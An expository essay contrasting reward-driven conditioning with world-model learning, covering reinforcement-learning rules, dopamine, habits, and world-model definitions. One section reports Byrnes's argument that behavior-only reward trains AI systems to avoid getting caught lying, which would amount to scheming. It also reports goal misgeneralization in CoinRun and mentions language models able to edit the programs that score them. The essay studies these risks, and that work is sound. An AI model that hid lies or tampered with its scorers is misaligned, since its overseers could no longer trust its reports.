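# Conditioning by Reward and Learning a World Model: Two Accounts of How Competence Is Learned

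## Reward, prediction and the two pictures of a learner

Psychologists and computer scientists have two long-standing accounts of how an animal or a machine learns to act well. In one, reward strengthens whatever response came just before it, until the learner reliably responds correctly to the situation. In the other, the learner builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to work out what to do.

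A plus-shaped maze with food at the end of its west arm shows the difference. A rat that enters from the south has to turn left at the junction to eat. After enough runs, two rats may behave identically even though one has learned only to turn left there and the other has learned the maze's layout and where the food is. If the experimenter then moves the food to the east arm, both rats still go west on the next run, because neither knows the food has moved. The experimenter next carries each rat to the east arm, lets it eat there, and returns it to the southern entrance. The rat that knows the maze now turns right, while the other still turns left, because eating in the east arm did not change its learned link between the junction and the turn. Its behavior will change only after repeated left turns without food and some chance right turns that lead to it. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response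 Learning*, describes how psychologists of the 1940s and 1950s argued over this maze, though the usual version of the test moves the rat's starting point instead of the food.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The rat's problem is a simple case of learning from reward what to do. The standard way to describe this general problem is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The *agent* is the learner and decision-maker, and the *environment* is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment responds with a new state and a single number, the *reward*. For the rat, the states could be positions in the maze and the actions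 could be turns, with a reward of 1 for reaching food and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

In symbols, the agent is in state Sₜ at time t, takes action Aₜ, and then receives reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in state Sₜ₊₁. A whole history looks like this:

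S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The environment is a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s. Nothing earlier than s and a appears in it. That is the "Markov" part, and it is really a demand on the state, which has to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The policy is π(a | s), the probability of choosing a in s. And the return is

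Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9 and the rat needs one step to reach the junction and another to reach the food, the return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and from the junction it is 1. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible.

Anything the agent can't change at will counts as part of its environment, which may include much of its own body. This holds even for things the agent fully understands. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it. The computation of reward is always part of the environment, because an agent that could rewrite its own reward would have no task left.

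The definition also does not specify whether the agent knows p. Every maze has a p, and both rats above face the same one, but only the rat that knows the maze has something like a copy of p in its head. Almost all of the dispute between the two accounts is about whether a given learner has such a copy and whether it uses it.

### Two training signals

A rat in a maze gets two kinds of feedback. After each step it sees what comes next, whether or not there is food, and can compare that with what it expected. Reward comes much less often and carries much less information, since it is only a single number for how well things went. The two signals also differ in kind, because a learner that predicts wrongly then sees the correct answer, while a reward only measures how good its action was and doesn't show what a better one would have been.

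(There is a snag in the terminology. Many systems that learn from reward also compute a prediction error, but the thing they predict is the reward itself. Here "prediction" as a training signal means prediction of what the learner will observe.)

A language model receives both signals, mostly one after the other. In pretraining it learns to predict text, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

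L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

which is the log-probability that the network, with its adjustable parameters Θ, gives to each token uᵢ after seeing the k tokens before it. Suppose the text reads "the rat turned left" and the network, having seen "the rat turned", gives "left" a probability of 0.2. The log of that is about −1.6. A small change to Θ raises it, and the process repeats over as many as trillions of tokens. Whatever the network predicted, the next input is the token that really came next in the text. So nothing the model puts out during pretraining has any effect on what it sees afterward, and in that sense it doesn't act at all.

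Reward comes in later, in post-training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) fits a language model into the framework above by taking the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token. The transition is then trivial, since the new state is the old text plus the new token. It is no longer trivial if the environment, such as a conversation or a web browser, adds text of its own. In the notation of *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the objective is to maximize the expected value of R(y, y*), where y is the model's answer, y* is a reference answer, and R can be as simple as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

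The reward can come from different sources. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, divides post-training into three types. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Preference tuning scores the model's answers with a learned model, typically a second network that imitates human ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores them with a program, such as a unit test for code. Van Duijn and colleagues explain a common algorithm for this third type, which samples several answers to the same question and compares their scores. If two of four answers are right, training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all four are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

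That already suggests how much reward training leans on what came before it. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the model seeks reward but pays a penalty for straying from its pretrained self. The best solution to that trade-off has a neat form:

π(v | x) ∝ π₀(v | x) · exp(r(x, v) / β)

Here π₀ is the pretrained model's probability for token v after text x, r is the estimated reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. If "left" starts out half as likely as "right" and earns a reward of 1 where "right" earns 0, then with β at 0.5 it ends up nearly four times as likely as "right". But a token with zero probability under the pretrained model stays at zero, however large its reward. Real training is messier, and how far reward can build something new is an open empirical question, but the formula is a good reason not to think of a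 language model as a blank slate before reward training.

Most large models learn roughly in order, first by prediction in pretraining and then by reward in post-training, but there are exceptions. Supervised fine-tuning happens after pretraining and is still prediction, only of better-chosen text. *LoopRPT* (2026) builds on work that turns next-token prediction into a reward problem, using ordinary pretraining text. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international report of that name.

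### The training method and the trained system

We can't determine what a system computes after training just from how engineers trained it. Many arguments about AI go wrong because people treat a description of the training as a description of what the trained system does.

A network can learn from reward alone, with no component trained to predict its environment. The learning rule adjusts parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely, but it doesn't restrict how the network computes those outputs. A policy takes in a state and gives out an action, so it can be a lookup table or an elaborate search through possible futures. If foresight helps with the task, and the network is large enough to carry out some form of lookahead internally, then parameters that produce lookahead will get more reward than those that don't, and training will favor them. A model-free method could therefore produce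 a system that plans, though whether it does so in practice is an empirical question.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A program can learn tic-tac-toe by keeping a table that lists, for each board position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position slightly toward the estimate for the later one. Against a shortsighted opponent, the program will learn to set traps several moves deep, and to an onlooker it would seem to be thinking ahead. Yet it has no model of its opponent and never searches more than one move ahead. Its apparent foresight comes entirely from the estimates it learned in earlier games. And a system trained only on prediction might have an excellent model of its surroundings but not use it to choose actions.

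### Four things that share a vocabulary

Some of the confusion comes from the word "reinforcement", which appears in the names of a problem, a family of methods, a theory of habit and a school of psychology, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

Reinforcement learning, in the broad sense, is the problem of learning from reward how to act. A planner with a perfect map of a maze and a rat that only knows to turn left are both solving this problem. So we can't infer whether a model relies on reflexes or habits just from the fact that a company trained it with reinforcement learning.

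Model-free learning is a *method* for solving the problem. It uses reward directly to learn a policy or estimates of how much reward each action brings, and has no separate part that predicts the environment.

Psychologists identify habits by testing behavior. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the time. A habit persists even when the animal no longer wants the outcome. Researchers commonly link habit to model-free learning, which has been a very fruitful hypothesis but is still a hypothesis. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues suggest instead that model-free and model-based learning both serve a single goal-directed system based on value, while habits are separate and involve no values. If they are right, an animal could fail the test for goal-directed action without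 running any standard model-free algorithm.

Behaviorism is a doctrine about how to study minds and, in its stronger forms, about what minds are. John B. Watson wanted psychology to drop introspection and stick to observable behavior. Clark Hull, a later and more mathematical behaviorist, advised his colleagues to think of an animal as a robot built from materials as unlike themselves as possible, to avoid reading human purposes into it. Edward Tolman accepted the advice about method but rejected the stimulus-response theory that usually came with it. As Goodman recounts, Tolman found Watson's approach a relief after introspection, called his own theory "purposive behaviorism", and used it to argue that rats have expectations. Similarly, using reward to train a network doesn't commit an engineer to any position on whether the network has anything worth calling a mind.

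### From Thorndike to Sutton and Barto

Edward Thorndike gave the reward account its classic form in 1911. His Law of Effect says that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that preceded the satisfaction, and that discomfort weakens it. The word "reinforcement" entered English-speaking psychology through a 1927 translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. B. F. Skinner based an influential experimental method on the Law of Effect, and Hull based a quantitative theory of habit on it. Tolman argued throughout the 1930s and 1940s that these accounts were missing something, which in 1948 he called the cognitive map, a term that lasted. From the late 1970s, Sutton and Barto turned ideas from animal learning into algorithms, and by the end of the 1980s this work had merged with the mathematics of optimal control that Richard Bellman developed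 in the 1950s. The resulting field, reinforcement learning, takes its name from Thorndike's side of the debate but includes both views. According to Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, model-free methods formalize Thorndike's view and model-based methods formalize Tolman's.

Each account is a claim that could be true or false of a particular system. On the conditioning account, the system acts well because past reward has set the strength of its responses, or its stored estimates of what each response is worth. On this account, the system copes with new situations to the extent that they resemble old ones, and nothing inside it represents what would happen if it acted differently. On the world-model account, the system represents its surroundings, updates that representation as new observations come in, and chooses its actions because of what the representation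 implies about their consequences.

The claims lead to different predictions. Drummond and Niv point out that an experimenter can change how much the outcome is worth or whether the action still produces it. A system that uses a model should adjust as soon as it learns of the change, while a system that runs on stored strengths should need fresh trial and error. Setting a new goal in familiar surroundings is a similar test. Researchers studying artificial networks can also look inside for an encoding of the surroundings, alter it, and check whether the output changes to match, an option Tolman and Hull lacked.

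Either claim can also be partly true. Dolan and Dayan treat the two kinds of control as likely the ends of a spectrum. The same rat can move along it with practice, acting on its knowledge of the outcome after a few sessions and out of habit after many.

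## Conditioning: what reward alone teaches

Psychologists distinguish Pavlovian from instrumental conditioning by what the reward depends on. In Pavlovian conditioning, a dog gets food after a signal such as a bell, no matter what it does, and it learns to salivate at the bell. In instrumental conditioning, an animal gets food only if it does something, such as press a lever, and it learns to do that more often. Skinner, who called instrumental conditioning "operant", thought all behavior was built from it.

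Conditioning can attach a very simple response to a complex situation. In a 1964 experiment that Crair (2025) describes in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, researchers gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs with people in them. The birds pecked at random at first but soon picked out the right pictures, even when the person was partly hidden. Sutton told Crair that reinforcement learning is "basically instrumental learning".

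Under Thorndike's law of effect, an account of instrumental conditioning, satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and discomfort weakens it. Thorndike (1911) adds in *Animal Intelligence* that greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. He defined a satisfying state by behavior, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to bring about. Learning also depends heavily on how soon the satisfaction follows the response. A cat soon learns to turn a button that opens its box after one second, but Thorndike thought it would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

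On this account, the satisfaction itself isn't part of what the animal learns. As Hearst describes Thorndike's view, the animals just came to "feel like" making a particular response in a particular place, without coming to expect anything.

### Four learning rules

The Rescorla-Wagner rule of 1972 is a model of Pavlovian conditioning. As Navarro sets it out in *RW1972*, the animal's expectation e of an outcome is a sum over the stimuli present, and each trial changes the strength v of each stimulus in proportion to how wrong the sum was:

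e = Σₖ xₖvₖ

Δvᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − e)

Here xₖ is 1 if stimulus k is present and 0 if not, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and α and β set how fast the animal learns about that stimulus and that outcome. If λ is 1 and αβ is 0.2, a tone has a strength of 0.89 after ten pairings with food. If a light then comes on together with the tone before the food arrives, the error is only 0.11 because the tone already leads the animal to expect most of the food. The light gains 0.02, whereas it would have gained 0.2 on its own. Psychologists call this blocking.

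The rule takes in which stimuli were present and what outcome followed, and it keeps one number per stimulus, its strength. It keeps no record of individual trials, so a strength of 0.5 might come from a few recent pairings or from a long history of pairings that the experimenter later stopped. The rule also treats each trial as a single unit and ignores the order of events within it.

Temporal-difference learning breaks the trial into steps. This rule and the two that follow it are standard material in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The learner keeps an estimate V of the return from each state, and after each step it adjusts the estimate for the state it has just left:

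V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error. It compares what the learner expected with what it got plus what it now expects. Suppose α is 0.2 and γ is 0.9 for the rat that has to turn left for food. On the first run, the starting point's value stays at zero because the junction has no value yet, but finding food raises the junction's value to 0.2. On the second run, reaching the junction produces a positive prediction error of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which raises the starting point's value to 0.036. Value spreads backward from the food one step per run. This partly solves the problem of Thorndike's slow door, because a state on the way to the reward can reinforce the actions that lead to it.

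The rule stores one number per state. It uses the next state only to look up that state's value. So although the rat has gone from the start to the junction every time, its table doesn't record that the start leads to the junction.

This leaves a gap. A rat that knows only how good each *place* is can't choose between left and right unless it also knows which place each turn leads to, and that is knowledge of the environment. Q-learning closes the gap by storing a value for each action in each state:

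Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The rat can now compare two numbers at the junction. The "max" term is the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the rat takes it, so a rat that sometimes explores at random can still learn the value of the best route. Each update uses a state, an action, a reward and the next state, but the rat keeps only the updated number, which researchers call a cached value.

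A policy-gradient method need not store values at all. It adjusts the parameters θ of the policy directly:

θ ← θ + αGₜ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ; θ)

The symbol ∇ marks the direction to change the parameters to make the action just taken more likely, and the return Gₜ scales the size of the change. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for turning left and another for turning right, and the two are equal, so the rat goes left half the time. It goes left and finds food, for a return of 1. With α at 0.2, the score for left rises by 0.1, the score for right falls by 0.1, and the chance of going left rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The update doesn't store the return, so the rat is now more likely to go left but has no record of how much food going left brings.

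Reinforcement learning researchers usually count both Q-learning and policy gradients as model-free, but policy gradients are closer to Thorndike's theory. Q-learning predicts how much reward will follow an action, while in Thorndike's theory a cat learns to act without predicting anything.

Many systems combine the two ideas. In an *actor-critic* method, the critic learns values as in temporal-difference learning, and the actor is a policy that training adjusts according to whether results were better or worse than the critic's estimate.

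### A lever that pays one pellet

Suppose a lever pays one food pellet per press, each press is a complete episode, and the learning rate is 0.2. There is no next state to consider, so Q-learning shrinks to

Q ← Q + 0.2(R − Q)

The cached value starts at zero and rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67 over the first five presses. After n presses it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 0.89 after ten. Each pellet raises the value by less than the one before, because the rat already expects more of the reward.

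Then the pellets stop, and over the next three presses the value drops to 0.71, 0.57 and 0.46. It falls only when the rat presses and gets no pellet. If the experimenter empties the feeder overnight and lets the rat look inside, the value is still 0.89 in the morning.

The cached value also doesn't record which reward it stands for. A lever that delivers a pellet on 89% of presses would end up with nearly the same value, and so would one that delivers equally rewarding sugar water. If the rat later loses its taste for pellets, the cached value can't reflect that, and psychologists use this to test for habits. As Drummond and Niv point out, such a learner can't correct only the outdated part of a value, because it never stored the parts.

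### Dopamine and the prediction error

Much of the biological interest in these rules comes from dopamine. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* reviews the classic account, in which dopamine neurons signal the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Their activity rises when an outcome is better than expected and dips when it is worse, and this signal adjusts the value of the cue that came before.

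There is good evidence for a signal like this in parts of the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one side for a high sound and the other for a low one. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose at rewards and dipped when a reward did not come. The dopamine response to the sound fell at first, then grew over training.

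But dopamine does not seem to be only about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats learning that one neutral cue follows another. There was no reward, so a pure reward prediction error would have been zero throughout. Dopamine release still tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, which is closer to what a learner would need to build a model of its surroundings.

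A more basic challenge concerns the fixed learning rate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave thirsty mice a brief tone followed by sugar water. One group had a minute between trials and the other had ten. The mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 trials on average to learn the association, and those with ten-minute gaps needed 8.8. With a fixed learning rate like the 0.2 above, both groups should have needed about the same number. Total training time was about the same for both, so nine out of ten trials in the faster schedule seem to have added nothing. Dopamine responses to the tone showed the same tenfold difference, and the pattern also held for a tone that predicted a shock.

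One could keep the standard rule by letting the learning rate grow with the time between rewards, but nothing in the rule explains why it should. Burke and colleagues prefer a different kind of model, in which a reward triggers learning about which cues came *before* it. This is still disputed. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a cue's link to reward more when they arrive without a cue than when a different cue precedes them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may group the two cues together, which would protect the original link when a cue precedes every reward.

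### Do habits store values?

For the past two decades, the usual computational theory has been that habits are cached values. As the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes it, an agent learns from reward and punishment what an action is worth in a context over the long run, then acts on that value instead of on its current needs or its knowledge of cause and effect. This explains why a well-trained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

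Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, think this account is wrong to base habits on values. They note that in older theories, and some recent ones, habits form through repetition whether or not the action was rewarded. They also point out that disabling different brain regions separates habitual from goal-directed behavior quite cleanly, yet model-free and model-based values tend to appear in overlapping circuits, mostly the ones that goal-directed behavior depends on.

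Their alternative, which Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig develop in *Habits without Values*, is a habit system that strengthens whatever the animal has recently done. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple version of such a rule. For the action taken, the habit strength H changes by

H ← H + α(1 − H)

and for each action not taken it shrinks toward zero at the same rate. Reward doesn't appear anywhere in it.

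On the lever, with the same learning rate and the same start at zero, this habit strength is 0.67 after five presses and 0.89 after ten, the same as the cached value. If the pellets then stop, three more presses lower the cached value to 0.46 but raise the habit strength to 0.95, because habit strength grows with each press whether or not it is rewarded.

Real rats do eventually stop pressing. In the model, this happens because a separate, value-based system shares control. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent with two actions, A and B, where A was rewarded half the time and B never was. After 1,000 trials they swapped the reward probabilities. The value-based system soon came to favor B, but the habit system kept favoring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for some time. The habit system can therefore pick up good behavior without recording what made it good, because the value-based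 system chose that behavior often.

Alongside the law of effect, Thorndike proposed a law of exercise, which says that a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation the more often the animal makes it there. He thought that a mildly satisfying or indifferent response made often might become more closely connected with the situation than a more satisfying one made rarely.

To test the theories against each other, an experimenter has to vary how often people do something separately from how much reward it brings. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, did this and found that the choices people made more often during training became stronger habits. These habits were largely unrelated to the value-based measures that other researchers use. The computational modeling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual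 control under time pressure* also supported the view that people learn habits through repetition alone.

The most direct evidence comes from the mice that sorted sounds. In the tail of the striatum, Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine activity that followed movement rather than reward. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not change it significantly. It shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound, and it grew again when a burst of white noise replaced a familiar sound. This looks like an *action* prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and what it was likely to do. When the researchers stimulated this dopamine activity as a mouse responded to a sound, the mouse became more likely to respond to that sound in the same way again.

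In modeling and experiments, however, Greenstreet and colleagues found that an action prediction error could consolidate good choices, but that the reward-based system was needed to discover them. *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* (2017) defends the value-based view of habit, accepting that the basic model-free algorithms fit habits poorly but looking for ways to extend them. Some of the disagreement is about how to define habit. Collingwood's doctoral thesis (2025) points out that experimenters have defined habits as independent of reward, while modelers have mostly built them out of reward prediction errors. The recent results are good evidence that repetition alone strengthens some responses, but they don't rule out a role for cached values in other behavior that people call habit.

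### What does a rewarded system pursue?

People often say that a reinforcement learning system tries to maximize reward. The training process does push in that direction, but it's a further claim that the trained system has reward as its aim. In a 2022 essay called "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it usually won't. The test he had in mind is a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. A system that reliably takes the reward is a reward optimizer in his sense. His argument, which is about policy-gradient methods, goes roughly like this:

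1. Reward changes the network. In the policy-gradient rule it is a multiplier on an update, and the policy need never observe it.
2. An update strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, those are computations for spotting trash and picking it up. Early in training the robot has no thoughts about reward for the update to strengthen.
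3. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot gets reward exactly when the trash is in the bin, training can't favor a robot that wants reward over one that wants trash in bins. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most of them care more about food and love.
4. Some theorems do guarantee that a learner ends up with the reward-maximizing policy, but they assume that it tries everything. A real agent won't, any more than a person has to try every drug.
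5. An agent that already cares about trash, and understands that seizing its own reward button would retrain it to care about the button, has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner concluded that a reward optimizer is possible but that we shouldn't expect one by default. His second premise has held up least well because, as he has since acknowledged, a language model has already learned what reward is from the text it was trained on before reward training starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that this training could strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce it spontaneously.

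The main objection is that the argument leaves out systems that plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an internet forum, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. His leading example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which searches through possible continuations of a game and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Gwern argues that the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program reaches the actual ends of games, the network's mistakes no longer affect its choice, and it picks the winning move. Go programs that search this way will give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because the search counts only wins, not the margin of victory.

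Turner replied that the judgments come from a network that past reward shaped, so the whole system could still pursue something that merely correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. That seems right for a shallow search and wrong for a very deep one. But AlphaZero can't settle whether a system wants the reward itself, because in Go the reward is the result of the game. The example does show that a system which plans with an accurate model and an explicit reward function has reward as its target because its designers put it there. Premises about which computations an update strengthens don't change this.

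Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, expects the opposite, that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that score well on their reward function. He worries about reward that depends only on outwardly visible behavior, because it turns a penalty for lying into a penalty for getting caught lying. As long as the overseers miss some lies, "don't get caught" predicts reward better than "don't lie" does, so training should gradually favor not getting caught. He doesn't think "don't lie" will win just because it is simpler. The game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, and "except when nobody will notice" is a similar exception.

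Byrnes calls his basic argument "not airtight", since training doesn't generally find the best possible policy. His argument is about a future AI that learns from reward and plans with a model, as he believes the brain does. He doesn't think today's language models fit that description, because most of their competence comes from pretraining.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Byrnes's argument doesn't require the AI to want reward for its own sake; the AI might want to write a great scientific paper. And Turner's third premise covers only what *always* accompanies reward in training, so it doesn't cover honesty if honesty and reward sometimes diverge. It remains an empirical question how closely a trained system's aim follows reward when training separates reward from what usually accompanies it, and what happens when training doesn't separate them.

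### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an actor-critic agent on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. After training, they put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

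The rat from the plus maze also went the wrong way when the food moved, but it couldn't see the food, whereas the agent had the coin in plain view. The agent kept its skill on the new levels but didn't pursue the goal its trainers intended. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, to distinguish it from the more familiar case where a system stops being competent.

They make the distinction exact by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes:

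p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function R, averaged over all candidate reward functions with prior weights η. The second is the probability of the path if the agent is a device that follows an arbitrary policy d. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but the first probability is higher on average. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. For a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. Nobody can do this calculation for a game as large as CoinRun, so there people judge whether a policy has a goal by how its behavior looks.

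"Goal" may overstate what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. Yet its critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to that value. So the actor was pursuing neither the coin nor the states its critic valued most. A tendency to go right, together with skill at getting past obstacles, would explain nearly everything it did.

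Later measurements support this reading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that moved right and jumped at random. The small advantage could come entirely from avoiding lava and monsters. At one point the trained agent was stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

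The failure is also fairly easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, then spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then handle coins anywhere.

CoinRun clearly supports Turner's third premise. Going right always accompanied reward in training, and the agent learned to go right. The 2% result fits Byrnes's expectation that training will find whatever predicts reward better, even if few cases show the difference.

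But that doesn't always happen. An agent can keep using a rough guide that is easy to learn despite a fair amount of evidence against it. In a maze game from the same study, the agent learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, the agent got reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless.

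None of these agents could have shown a desire for reward itself. They were small networks whose only input was the pixels of a game, and they had no way to tamper with their reward and no need to represent it. Language models, by contrast, have learned about reward, and some can edit the programs that score their work, so testing whether they desire reward itself requires separate experiments.

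## World models: what counts as one and how it guides a choice

A world model records where an action leads, which neither a cached value nor a habit strength does. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) quote the passage in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*.

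Craik's phrase is easy to agree with, partly because it leaves so much undefined. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people now apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and sometimes even policies. People who agree on every fact about a system can therefore still disagree about whether it has one.

### Competing definitions

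In reinforcement learning, a world model in the narrow sense is a *transition model*, a learned copy of the environment function p that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it as T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and pair it with a reward predictor R̂(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ). They trace the idea to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. An agent that can't see the whole state, like a rat that can't see around a corner, also has to work out the state from what it has observed so far.

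Researchers who look inside trained networks often use "world model" to mean something weaker, a *state representation*, which is an internal encoding of the current situation, such as which pieces are on which squares of a board. It doesn't have to predict anything. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a general version of this definition, in which a network has learned the world model if its internal activity matches the hidden variables that generated the data, up to some simple transformation.

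In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. For example, a foraging ant keeps a running record of its location, which lets it walk straight home, and a video game keeps a list of objects with their positions and properties. Marcus uses this definition to argue that language models lack world models. He doubts that a transition function would be enough for general intelligence, but concedes that it might cover any sort of model if "state" is read broadly enough.

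Other definitions require the model to capture causes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, quotes one of these in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, and illustrates why causes matter with four models of the solar system from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table holds memorized answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can compute what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Making the Sun heavier is an *intervention*, a change that someone imposes on the system from outside. A transition model that learned from enough examples of the agent's own actions can predict their effects but still fail on an intervention like this.

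Something can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A floor plan with a pin in it represents a state but predicts nothing. A program that predicts the next video frame from recent frames and a button press is a transition model, but it may keep no record of a treasure chest once the player looks away, and then it fails Marcus's test. The transition model matters most for choosing actions by their consequences, though it is useless without some representation of the current state.

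### When does a network contain a world model?

A world model is easy to locate when engineers build a component and train it to predict the next state, but it is harder to tell whether a network that learned only to produce good outputs has formed one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for deciding this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They deliberately leave out actions and their results, so their criteria are for a state representation.

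Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera, α, turns the room into an image, and a network f turns the image into motor commands. The candidate world model M is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. Split the network at some middle layer, so that f₁ is everything before it and f₂ everything after. The network contains the model if

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

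where φ takes the actual room and gives the robot's place on the floor plan, and g reads that place off the activity in the middle layer. The equation requires two routes to give the same answer. One goes directly from the room to the floor plan. The other photographs the room, runs the first half of the network and decodes the result.

Both φ and g have to be simple. Researchers usually require g to be linear, a weighted sum of the network's activity. If g could be arbitrarily complicated, it could compute the robot's position by itself, and researchers would learn nothing about the network from its success.

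Even then, the match could be trivial. If the camera hung from the ceiling, a weighted sum of the pixels might already give the robot's position, so finding it inside the network would be unsurprising. Li and colleagues call a model *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. By this standard, a language model that encodes where cities are hasn't necessarily learned a model of geography, because counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of some geography.

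The task can also make the match trivial. If engineers had trained the robot to announce its position, it would have to represent that position internally. Li and colleagues call a model *emergent* if no simple function can extract it from the output either.

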